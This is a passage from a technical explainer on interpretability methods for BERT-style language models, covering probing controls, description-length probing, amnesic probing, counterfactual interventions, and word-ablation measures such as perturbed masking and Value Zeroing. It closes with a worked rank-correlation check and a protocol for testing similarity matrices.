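A probe is trained, so it may have learned the task itself, using the hidden states only to identify each word. This objection doesn't apply to a similarity matrix, which requires no training beyond that of the language model.

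Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured the problem with deliberately meaningless labels. The real task was to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same in all sentences, so *cat* might always count as a preposition. A probe can get these tags right only by memorizing words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

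| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer with 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer with 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The largest probe was almost as accurate on random labels as on part-of-speech tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on the tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change comparisons between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy may come from making words easier to identify.

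Their control would not work for [MASK] states because they all belong to the same token. A suitable version could give each subject noun a random label, so that *pictures* might be labeled singular in every sentence.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that a model really encodes a property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind this, that hidden states cannot help with random labels. It describes a prompt-based probe that predicted 74.5% of random tags correctly, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real tags. This small gap made the probe look like the least selective of those tested, although a different test had suggested the opposite.

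### Description length

A probe's accuracy also doesn't measure how hard that accuracy was to achieve. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead count the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. The better a probe predicts the labels, the fewer bits it takes to send them.

In one version of the method, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block has no probe to help, so each label costs log₂ K bits, where K is the number of classes. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block. The total is

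L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block and pᵢ is the probability from the probe trained on the first i blocks. Suppose there are 1,000 labels, each singular or plural. The first 100 cost 1 bit each. If the next 400 cost 0.4 bits each and the last 500 cost 0.2 bits each, the total is 100 + 160 + 100 = 360 bits. Guessing would take 1,000 bits, so the compression is 1,000/360 = 2.8. The compression of 2.45 for BERT's layer 9 means that each label cost about 0.41 bits.

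The description length is shorter when a probe can learn a real pattern from a few examples than when it has to memorize every word. Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with ELMo's word vectors before the first contextual layer. The probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the description length was 302 kilobits for the random tags and only 173 for the real ones. Accuracy gave the wrong result for eight of the ten probe designs they tried on these vectors, while the description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

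The random tags took more bits to encode in higher layers, reaching 717 kilobits in the second contextual layer. This supports the objection in *Probing via Prompting*, because the number of bits needed to memorize words depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe.

### Information the model doesn't use

In minimum description length probing, a short code shows that a property is easy to read from the hidden states, but the model may not use that property to make its predictions. The same objection applies to similarity matrices, since two vectors can be similar in a way that does not affect the output.

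Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by removing properties from BERT's hidden states. They trained a linear probe, removed the direction it relied on, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until probes did no better than choosing the most common label. For a probe with a single weight vector θ, each removal multiplies the state by

P = I − θθᵀ / |θ|²

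In the example with θ = (0, 3), removing the component along θ turns both (10, 1) and (10, −1) into (10, 0), so no probe can tell them apart. The altered state then goes to the prediction head. As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions.

Their results for the final [MASK] states were as follows. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 57% of the hidden words correctly.

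| Property | Most common label (%) | Probe accuracy (%) | Words correct without the property (%) | Words correct without random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 31.8 | 84.4 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 86.1 | 90.7 | 48.4 | 56.9 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.5 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.2 | 56.2 | 57.3 |

The probe for the start of a phrase beat its baseline by 26 points, but removing this property hardly affected BERT's predictions. The probe for names beat its baseline by less than 5 points, but removing that property lowered BERT's accuracy by about 9 points. In a similar test without masking, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance across the six properties was only 0.085.

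This shows only that the prediction head makes little use of phrase boundaries. When Elazar and colleagues removed phrase-boundary information from earlier layers, removing it from the middle layers had the largest effect on predictions. The method also removes only the information a linear probe can find.

The test without masking is relevant to matrices from completed sentences, where the model can see the predicted word. Removing part-of-speech information harmed predictions most at layer 11 when the words were visible, but around layer 3 and at layer 12 when they were masked. Kalouli and colleagues used layer 11 for their matrix, so its vectors may play a different role in a completed sentence than they did when the model filled the blank.

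Removing directions can also remove more information than intended. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the tests on visible words, where BERT's initial accuracy is 94.1%. To remove grammatical relations, the original method needed 779 projections in a 768-dimensional space. Accuracy fell to 8.7%, but removing random directions lowered it further, to 4.7%, so the drop cannot be attributed to the loss of grammatical relations in particular.

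Mean projection, a newer method, removes one direction for each class, the difference between the average state of that class and the average of all the others. This took only 41 projections and lowered accuracy to 79.5%, while 41 random projections left it at 94.0%. LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about a property, lowered accuracy to 86.8%. So BERT seems to use grammatical relations, but much less than the original method suggested. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not retest phrase boundaries, but the original method's tendency to remove too much would exaggerate their importance, so it can't explain why removing them had so little effect.

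### Reversing singular and plural

A stronger test changes a property to its opposite and checks whether the prediction changes accordingly. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, gave BERT base sentences such as "The author that the teachers admire [MASK] happy" and compared the probabilities of *is* and *are*. Using a series of probes, they found eight directions that separate singular from plural subjects, then altered the hidden states along them:

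h′ = h − α Σⱼ λⱼ bⱼ

Each bⱼ is one of the directions, and λⱼ is the state's coordinate along it. Setting α to 1 removes the information, and setting it to 2 produces a mirror image. The effect was strongest at α = 5. When Hao and Linzen altered all positions at layer 8, BERT's accuracy in choosing the verb form fell from 91.7% to 15.4%. At layer 12, altering only the [MASK] state was enough to lower it to 7.6%.

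The change also didn't affect BERT's predictions for words other than nouns and verbs, whereas altering eight random directions made those predictions far worse. Earlier interventions had weaker effects. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) reports changing the masked verb's state along directions related to relative clauses, and according to Hao and Linzen, the largest effect was at most 35 percentage points.

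Such a change could easily have little effect on a cosine. If the eight directions accounted for an average share (about 1%) of a state's squared length, the cosine between the old and new states after mirroring them would be 1 − 2 × 8/768 = 0.98. Even at α = 5, it would be 0.88.

A matrix could also miss the link between a subject and its verb. Lasri and colleagues found that BERT uses separate encodings of number for nouns and verbs. If the plural direction for nouns is at right angles to the one for verbs, the fact that *pictures* and *do* are both plural adds nothing to their dot product, even though one determines the other. In addition, most of the information about number reaches the verb indirectly, through other tokens, between layers 3 and 8.

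For current models, some researchers use the results of interventions as the probe's labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes for two left-to-right models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes predict whether a hidden state from the model's written-out reasoning will lead to the correct answer when researchers patch it into a run without that reasoning.

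Earlier reasoning states succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by recognizing a state's position. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves the success rate there but removes any link between the labels and individual states. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control, with an average AUROC advantage of 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen. AUROC measures how well a probe ranks successful states above failed ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. These probes distinguish successful states from failed ones, but showing that the probe's direction makes a state succeed would require a further intervention on that direction alone, like the one on BERT's verbs.

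The same approach could test whether BERT ignores the quantifier in "All insects have [MASK]". Researchers would first train a probe to tell from the final [MASK] state whether the sentence contains *all* or *no*. The 238 quantifier pairs of Kalouli and colleagues would be too few, because a linear probe with 768 weights could probably fit any labels for 476 states, but researchers could generate more pairs from the same templates. If even a flexible probe failed on new sentences, the quantifier could hardly have influenced the prediction. If a linear probe succeeded, researchers could reverse the state's component along the probe's direction and measure whether *legs* becomes less probable.

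## Testing the matrix by removing context words

Researchers can test whether *insects* is a reason for predicting *wings* by hiding *insects* and measuring how much less probable *wings* becomes. These experiments, called ablations, measure influence directly, so researchers can check a similarity matrix against them. Ablations have weaknesses too, because hiding a word creates a new and sometimes odd sentence.

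### Perturbed masking

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, introduced an ablation that suits BERT because it hides words behind the [MASK] token BERT knows from training. For the sentence "All insects have wings", they would first mask the target, *wings*, and record the model's state at that position. They would then mask a context word as well, for example *insects*, and record the state again. The influence of context word j on target i is the difference between the two results:

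f(i, j) = d(h(i, s₁), h(i, s₂))

Here s₁ is the sentence with only the target masked, s₂ is the sentence with both words masked, and h(i, s) is the hidden state at the target's position. Wu and colleagues tried two versions of d, the Euclidean distance between the two states and the fall in the target's probability, p(i | s₁) − p(i | s₂).

Suppose that *wings* has a probability of 0.10 in "All insects have [MASK]" and 0.02 in "All [MASK] have [MASK]", and that *nothing* has 0.01 in the first and 0.03 in the second. The influence of *insects* is then 0.08 on *wings* and −0.02 on *nothing*, which means that *insects* lowered the probability of *nothing*. The distance version would give the same number for both candidates because they share one [MASK] state.

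The probability version also takes less computation than a similarity matrix from completed sentences. One extra run of the model for each context word gives the new probability of every word in the vocabulary. The insect sentence needs three extra runs, whereas a matrix with ten predictions needs ten.

Wu and colleagues measured how much each word in a sentence influences every other word and drew the results as a heat map. In "this will be a little different", masking *different* strongly affected the predictions for the words before it, which fits the grammar because *different* is the head of the phrase. They then built parse trees from these influences without training a probe.

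On 7,422 short newspaper sentences, the distance version placed 58.6% of the links correctly and the probability version 52.7%. Linking each word to the next gave 49.5%, and BERT with random parameters gave 16.9%. On a second set of 1,000 sentences, the distance version scored higher than the next-word rule (41.7% against 35.0%), but the probability version did not (34.1%). Wu and colleagues concluded that the method mostly recovers simple links between nearby words. However, a parse tree is an indirect standard, because one word can affect the prediction of another without a grammatical link between them.

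### Value Zeroing

Masking an input word changes the queries and keys in every layer, and so changes the attention weights of all the other words. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues, 2023) introduces Value Zeroing, which measures what a word contributes within a single layer while these weights stay the same. The study also measured how well probes can distinguish singular from plural using the [MASK] state.

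Value Zeroing sets the value vectors of one token j to zero in all heads of a layer. It leaves the queries and keys alone and computes the rest of the layer as usual, including the feed-forward network. The score is the cosine distance between the two versions of token i's new state:

C(i, j) = 1 − cos(hᵢ, hᵢ⁻ʲ)

where hᵢ is the normal state and hᵢ⁻ʲ is the state without the value vectors of j. Both vectors belong to the same token, before and after a change. In a similarity matrix, the two vectors belong to different words.

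Suppose a layer only adds vectors. The [MASK] state starts as (1, 0), and attention adds (1, 0) from *all* and (0, 1) from *insects*, so the new state is (2, 1). Without *insects* it would be (2, 0), which has a cosine of 0.89 with the normal state and a distance of 0.11. Without *all* it would be (1, 1), with a cosine of 0.95 and a distance of 0.05. *Insects* therefore has about twice the influence of *all*. But the hidden state of *insects* could be (−1, 2), which has a cosine of 0 with (2, 1). A matrix that compared these two states would show a white cell for *insects*, even though it has more influence than *all*.

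Rogue dimensions, the extreme coordinates that dominate the cosine in BERT's layer 11, seem to do little harm to Value Zeroing. Mohebbi and colleagues normalized the states as Timkey and van Schijndel recommended and saw no noticeable difference in the scores. Euclidean distance and rank correlation gave the same pattern. They suggest this is because they compare each token only with itself. If an extreme coordinate has nearly the same value before and after the change, it makes all the distances smaller but hardly affects their order. The same coordinate can differ a lot between two different words.

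### Sentences with a known cue

Mohebbi and colleagues tested their method on 4,276 sentences in which one word, the cue, determines the correct word for [MASK]. In "Jeffrey has not passed [MASK] museums", the cue *museums* requires *these* rather than *this*. In "Many teenagers were helping [MASK]", *teenagers* requires *themselves* rather than *herself*. They fine-tuned a copy of BERT on half of the sentences and used the other half for testing. BERT chose the correct word 96% of the time even without fine-tuning, so it presumably relied on the cue in most sentences.

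A good measure of influence should therefore give the cue a high score. Raw attention weights did worse at this than random scores, and Value Zeroing did better than the other methods that track how a layer mixes words. One of those other methods combines attention with vector lengths, the residual connection and normalization, but stops before the feed-forward network. Its scores suggested that BERT hardly used the cue.

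The second test compared layers. If a layer brings more information from the cue to [MASK], a probe should find it easier to read singular or plural from the [MASK] state there. The third test was an ablation. Mohebbi and colleagues blanked out each word in the input and measured

p(correct | whole sentence) − p(correct | sentence without the word)

counting only the correct word and its wrong alternative as possible answers. They then compared these differences with each method's scores, combined across layers. The table gives the rank correlations for BERT without fine-tuning. (For the probing test, they left out the step in which ALTI multiplies its layers together.)

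| Method | Correlation with probing across layers | Correlation with the effect of blanking words |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| Attention weights | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Weights and vector lengths | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Weights, lengths, residual connection and normalization | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| ALTI | −0.01 | 0.17 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.65 | 0.26 |

The correlation of 0.65 is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because it rests on only 12 data points, one for each layer of BERT base. The probe's score also rises steadily from layer to layer, so any method that gives the cue more weight in higher layers will correlate with it. One gradient method, which gives the cue more weight in the early layers, had a correlation of −0.96.

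The ablation tests more directly why BERT chose a word, but the best correlation was only 0.26. The two rankings therefore share about 7% of their variance (0.26 squared). Fine-tuning raised the correlation only to 0.31.

Some of the disagreement may be noise. If only *museums* matters, blanking any other word barely changes the probability, so the ranking of those other words is mostly chance. In "The pictures of some hat [MASK] scaring Marcus", blanking *pictures* lowered the probability of the correct verb by 0.99, and Value Zeroing also ranked *pictures* as the main influence. But the methods also measure different things, since Value Zeroing changes one layer at a time while blanking a word changes the whole calculation.

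The study did not include similarity matrices. There is little reason to expect a matrix to do better than Value Zeroing, because its cosines leave out the attention weights and the value vectors.

### Unnatural sentences

BERT's training masked no more than 15% of the tokens in a text, but "All [MASK] have [MASK]" masks two of its four words. If *wings* becomes less probable, part of the change may come from the unusually high proportion of masked words rather than the loss of *insects*. The problem is worse for models fine-tuned to classify texts, because they may no longer treat [MASK] as a missing word.

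Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, proposed solving this through training. In each batch, half of the texts stay intact and the other half have a random share of their tokens masked, from 0% to 100%. A statistical test then checks whether a masked text still produces typical values inside the model. They fine-tuned RoBERTa this way on 16 classification datasets and compared nine methods of ranking words by importance. Methods that work by masking words became more faithful and generally did better than gradient-based ones.

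Madsen and colleagues count a ranking of words by importance as faithful only if masking its top words harms the model's performance more than masking random words. The same test could be applied to a similarity matrix. If masking the words with the darkest cells lowers the probability of *wings* no more than masking random words does, the colours do not identify the words that mattered to the prediction.

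How a word is removed also affects the result. Deleting *insects* leaves "All have [MASK]", which turns *all* into a pronoun and moves the later words forward by one place. Masking *insects* keeps its position, so the model can still infer that a plural noun is missing. Replacing it with *cars* keeps the sentence natural but adds information about cars. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that results depend on this choice and recommends comparing methods only when the changes are identical.

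### Redundant words and interactions

Ablation can also miss a word whose information is available elsewhere. In "The actor said he forgot [MASK] lines", both *actor* and *he* point to *his*. Suppose that *his* has a probability of 0.95 in the full sentence, 0.94 without *actor*, 0.93 without *he* and 0.60 without both. The separate drops are 0.01 and 0.02, but the joint drop is 0.35. Someone who masked one word at a time would conclude that neither mattered much. The difference,

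0.35 − (0.01 + 0.02) = 0.32

is an interaction between the two words, and no list of separate scores can show it.

Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024), in *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?*, studied 1,435 passages from biographies, each with two to six words that revealed the person's gender. The model had to predict the last pronoun. According to Value Zeroing, BERT's state for the pronoun drew mostly on the first of these words, while GPT-2's drew mostly on the last.

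They confirmed this with a second experiment. They wrote a version of each passage about someone of the opposite gender, copied the value vectors of one cue from that version into the original run, and measured how much less probable the correct pronoun became. The copied vectors come from a normal text, unlike a vector of zeros. Changing the first cue again had the largest effect on BERT, and later cues had larger effects on GPT-2, except in passages with only two cues.

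Redundancy therefore does not always hide a word's influence. But even if removing the second cue has little effect, that cue might be enough for BERT if the first were missing. A similarity matrix might colour all the gendered words alike, because their vectors have gender in common whether or not the model relied on those words.

Lai, Lalwani and Zhang (2020), in *Context Analysis for Pre-trained Masked Language Models*, dealt with redundancy by masking more and more words. They trained their own version of BERT and analysed almost 13,000 English sentences, using each word in turn as the target. In one procedure, they repeatedly masked the context word that mattered least until the target's log probability had fallen by 0.2, an 18% drop in the probability itself. BERT reached this point after losing about a quarter of the context, so by this standard it uses the other three quarters.

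The other procedure masked the most important words first, until the prediction was no better than with the whole context hidden. This required masking only about 35% of the words. For a sentence about the most comfortable fabric to wear in hot weather, the essential words for predicting *fabric* were *cotton* and *wear*. A matrix with one or two dark cells may therefore make it seem that BERT used much less of the sentence than it did.

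The effect of removing one word also depends on which other words remain visible. Masking every pair of words would reveal some of these interactions, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from three in a sentence with three context words to 171 in a sentence with 19.

### Later uses

Recent studies have used perturbed masking to study language. In *Constructions are Revealed in Word Distributions*, Rozner, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) compared RoBERTa's predictions for one masked word with and without a second mask elsewhere in the sentence. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and accounts for every word in the vocabulary.

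Rozner and colleagues' main example is *so … that*. In "It was so big that it fell over", the grammar requires *so*, but in "I was so happy that I was freed", *very* would also work. RoBERTa's probability for *so* was enough to tell the two types apart in 98.2% of 277 sentences. They also wrote 31 sentences with several clauses beginning with *that*. In all of them, the *that* introducing the result influenced *so* more than any other word did.

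*So* and *that* are function words, which Kalouli and colleagues believed masked models neglect. The result is for RoBERTa and a different construction, so it does not contradict their findings about quantifiers. But it shows that removing words can detect the influence of function words. Nobody has shown that a white cell in the matrix reliably indicates that a word has no influence.

Kajikawa, Isono and Wilcox (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Storage Cost in Sentence Comprehension*, used BERT to estimate how much a reader has to keep in mind. At each point in a sentence, they masked all the later words and measured how much BERT's predictions for those words changed when they also masked one of the earlier words. Adding up these changes gives the memory load in bits. The total averaged 303 bits for sentences like "The reporter who the senator who Mary met attacked ignored the president"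 and 251 bits for easier versions. The measure also improved predictions of how long people take to read each word.

Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, removed words from the reasoning that four newer models write out before answering. These Qwen and Gemma models read from left to right. In one example, deleting *and* lowered the probability of *complete* as the next word from 14.4% to 8.5%, so *significant* overtook it at 12.1%. The researchers then asked the models whether deleting a word would change the next one. For words where it did, the Qwen models wrongly answered no 31% to 80% of the time, depending on the model and the test, and the Gemma models 11% to 46%. People who reviewed 150 of the words that one model had dismissed considered 87% of them unnecessary for the reasoning.

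If influential words are often irrelevant to the meaning, a method based on similarity of meaning will miss them. But a change in the top prediction can exaggerate a context word's influence when two candidates are close, as *complete* and *significant* were.

Jiang and colleagues also suppressed one such word in the question by setting its key and value vectors to zero, which improved accuracy on a mathematics test by up to 8.9 percentage points. They caution that information from the word may already have passed to later tokens, and that a word with a zero key still receives some attention. Value Zeroing has both limitations too, because the word keeps its full attention weight although it contributes nothing, and other tokens may have taken in information from it at earlier layers.

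*VISTA* (2026) scores each word of a prompt partly by how much the direction of the prompt's vector changes when that word is removed. Like Value Zeroing, it uses the cosine to compare a vector before and after a removal.

### The closest tests of cosine similarity

No published study appears to have compared a matrix of predictions and context words with the effects of removing those words. The closest is by Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, who tested a measure that includes a cosine. They took the output o of an attention layer and asked how much each weighted value vector αv adds in the direction of o:

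c = (o · αv) / |o|² = α × (|v| / |o|) × cos(o, v)

The contributions of all tokens add up to 1, and a negative value means a token works against the overall result. In the earlier example about what a bird does not do, the weighted vectors were (3, 1) for [MASK], (1, 1) for *bird* and (−2, 0) for *not*, with a sum of (2, 2). Their contributions are 1.0, 0.5 and −0.5. The word *not* had a score of zero under ALTI, but under this measure it opposes the result as strongly as *bird* supports it.

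Cunningham and Cirone tested the measure on four left-to-right models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They ranked the tokens by the size of their contributions, set the value vectors of the top ones to zero, and recorded how much worse the model predicted the text. They left out attention sinks because removing them would have disrupted the model regardless of the tokens' meaning. Contribution weights identified important tokens better than attention weights did, with or without vector lengths, for every model and every share of tokens removed. The direction of the vectors mattered more than their length.

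A cosine can therefore help identify influential words. But this measure, like ALTI and unlike a similarity matrix, compares a sum with its parts. It also multiplies the cosine by the attention weight and the relative length.

Xiao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Evidence*, used a cosine more like the one in a similarity matrix. When training a small model to reason, they looked for tokens whose last-layer states were similar to those at points where the model was uncertain what to write next. Training on these tokens as well as the uncertain ones raised average mathematics scores by 0.8 to 1.5 points. They argue that two states with a cosine close to 1 lead to nearly the same predictions for the next word, but this would not mean that one state had influenced the other. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that experiments on individual positions would better support their distinction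 between the two kinds of token. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) argues more generally that cosine similarity "measures geometry, not computation", so causal claims need interventions such as ablation.

### A worked check and a protocol

Suppose that BERT predicts *wings* for "All flying insects have [MASK]". The table compares invented cosines with the drop in the probability of *wings* when someone masks each context word:

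| Context word | Cosine with *wings* | Rank | Drop in probability | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flying | 0.62 | 1 | 0.01 | 4 |
| insects | 0.55 | 2 | 0.40 | 1 |
| have | 0.30 | 3 | 0.05 | 2 |
| all | 0.20 | 4 | 0.02 | 3 |

With D for the difference between a word's two ranks and n for the number of words, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 ΣD² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × (9 + 1 + 1 + 1) / (4 × 15) = −0.2

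The darkest cell belongs to the word whose removal changed the prediction least. But a single sentence is weak evidence. Four words can be ranked in 24 orders, and four of these have a correlation of at least 0.8 with the order found by removing words, so a random matrix would score that well in about one sentence out of six.

A proper test needs many sentences and a few safeguards:

1. Choose the model, the layer and the vector for the predicted word before looking at any results.
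2. Collect several hundred sentences, including some in which a function word decides the answer. Add sentences with a known cue to check that the removal test itself works.
3. Standardize the vectors to limit the effect of rogue dimensions.
4. Put random words in the blank, calculate their average cosine with each context word, and subtract this baseline from the cells in that word's column.
5. Mask each context word in turn and record the change in the logarithm of the predicted word's probability. Drops from 0.50 to 0.41 and from 0.10 to 0.01 are both 0.09, but the second makes the word ten times less likely.
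6. Repeat the removals with natural replacements instead of masks, and mask pairs of words in some of the sentences.
7. Calculate the rank correlation for each sentence and average the results. Do the same for shuffled cells, attention weights, distance from the blank, and cosines between input embeddings.

If the input embeddings do as well as the matrix, the matrix's colours reflect general associations between words, and running the model on the sentence has added nothing. Content words and function words also need separate results, because a matrix could score well on average by ranking *insects* above *have*, even if its white cells under *all* and *not* were wrong.

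Researchers should also record whether masking a word lowers or raises the probability. *Pork* made *bacon* less likely in the priming experiment, so masking *pork* would raise the probability of *bacon*. Correlating the cosines separately with the signed changes and with their absolute values would show whether dark cells mark words that support the prediction or words that merely affect it.
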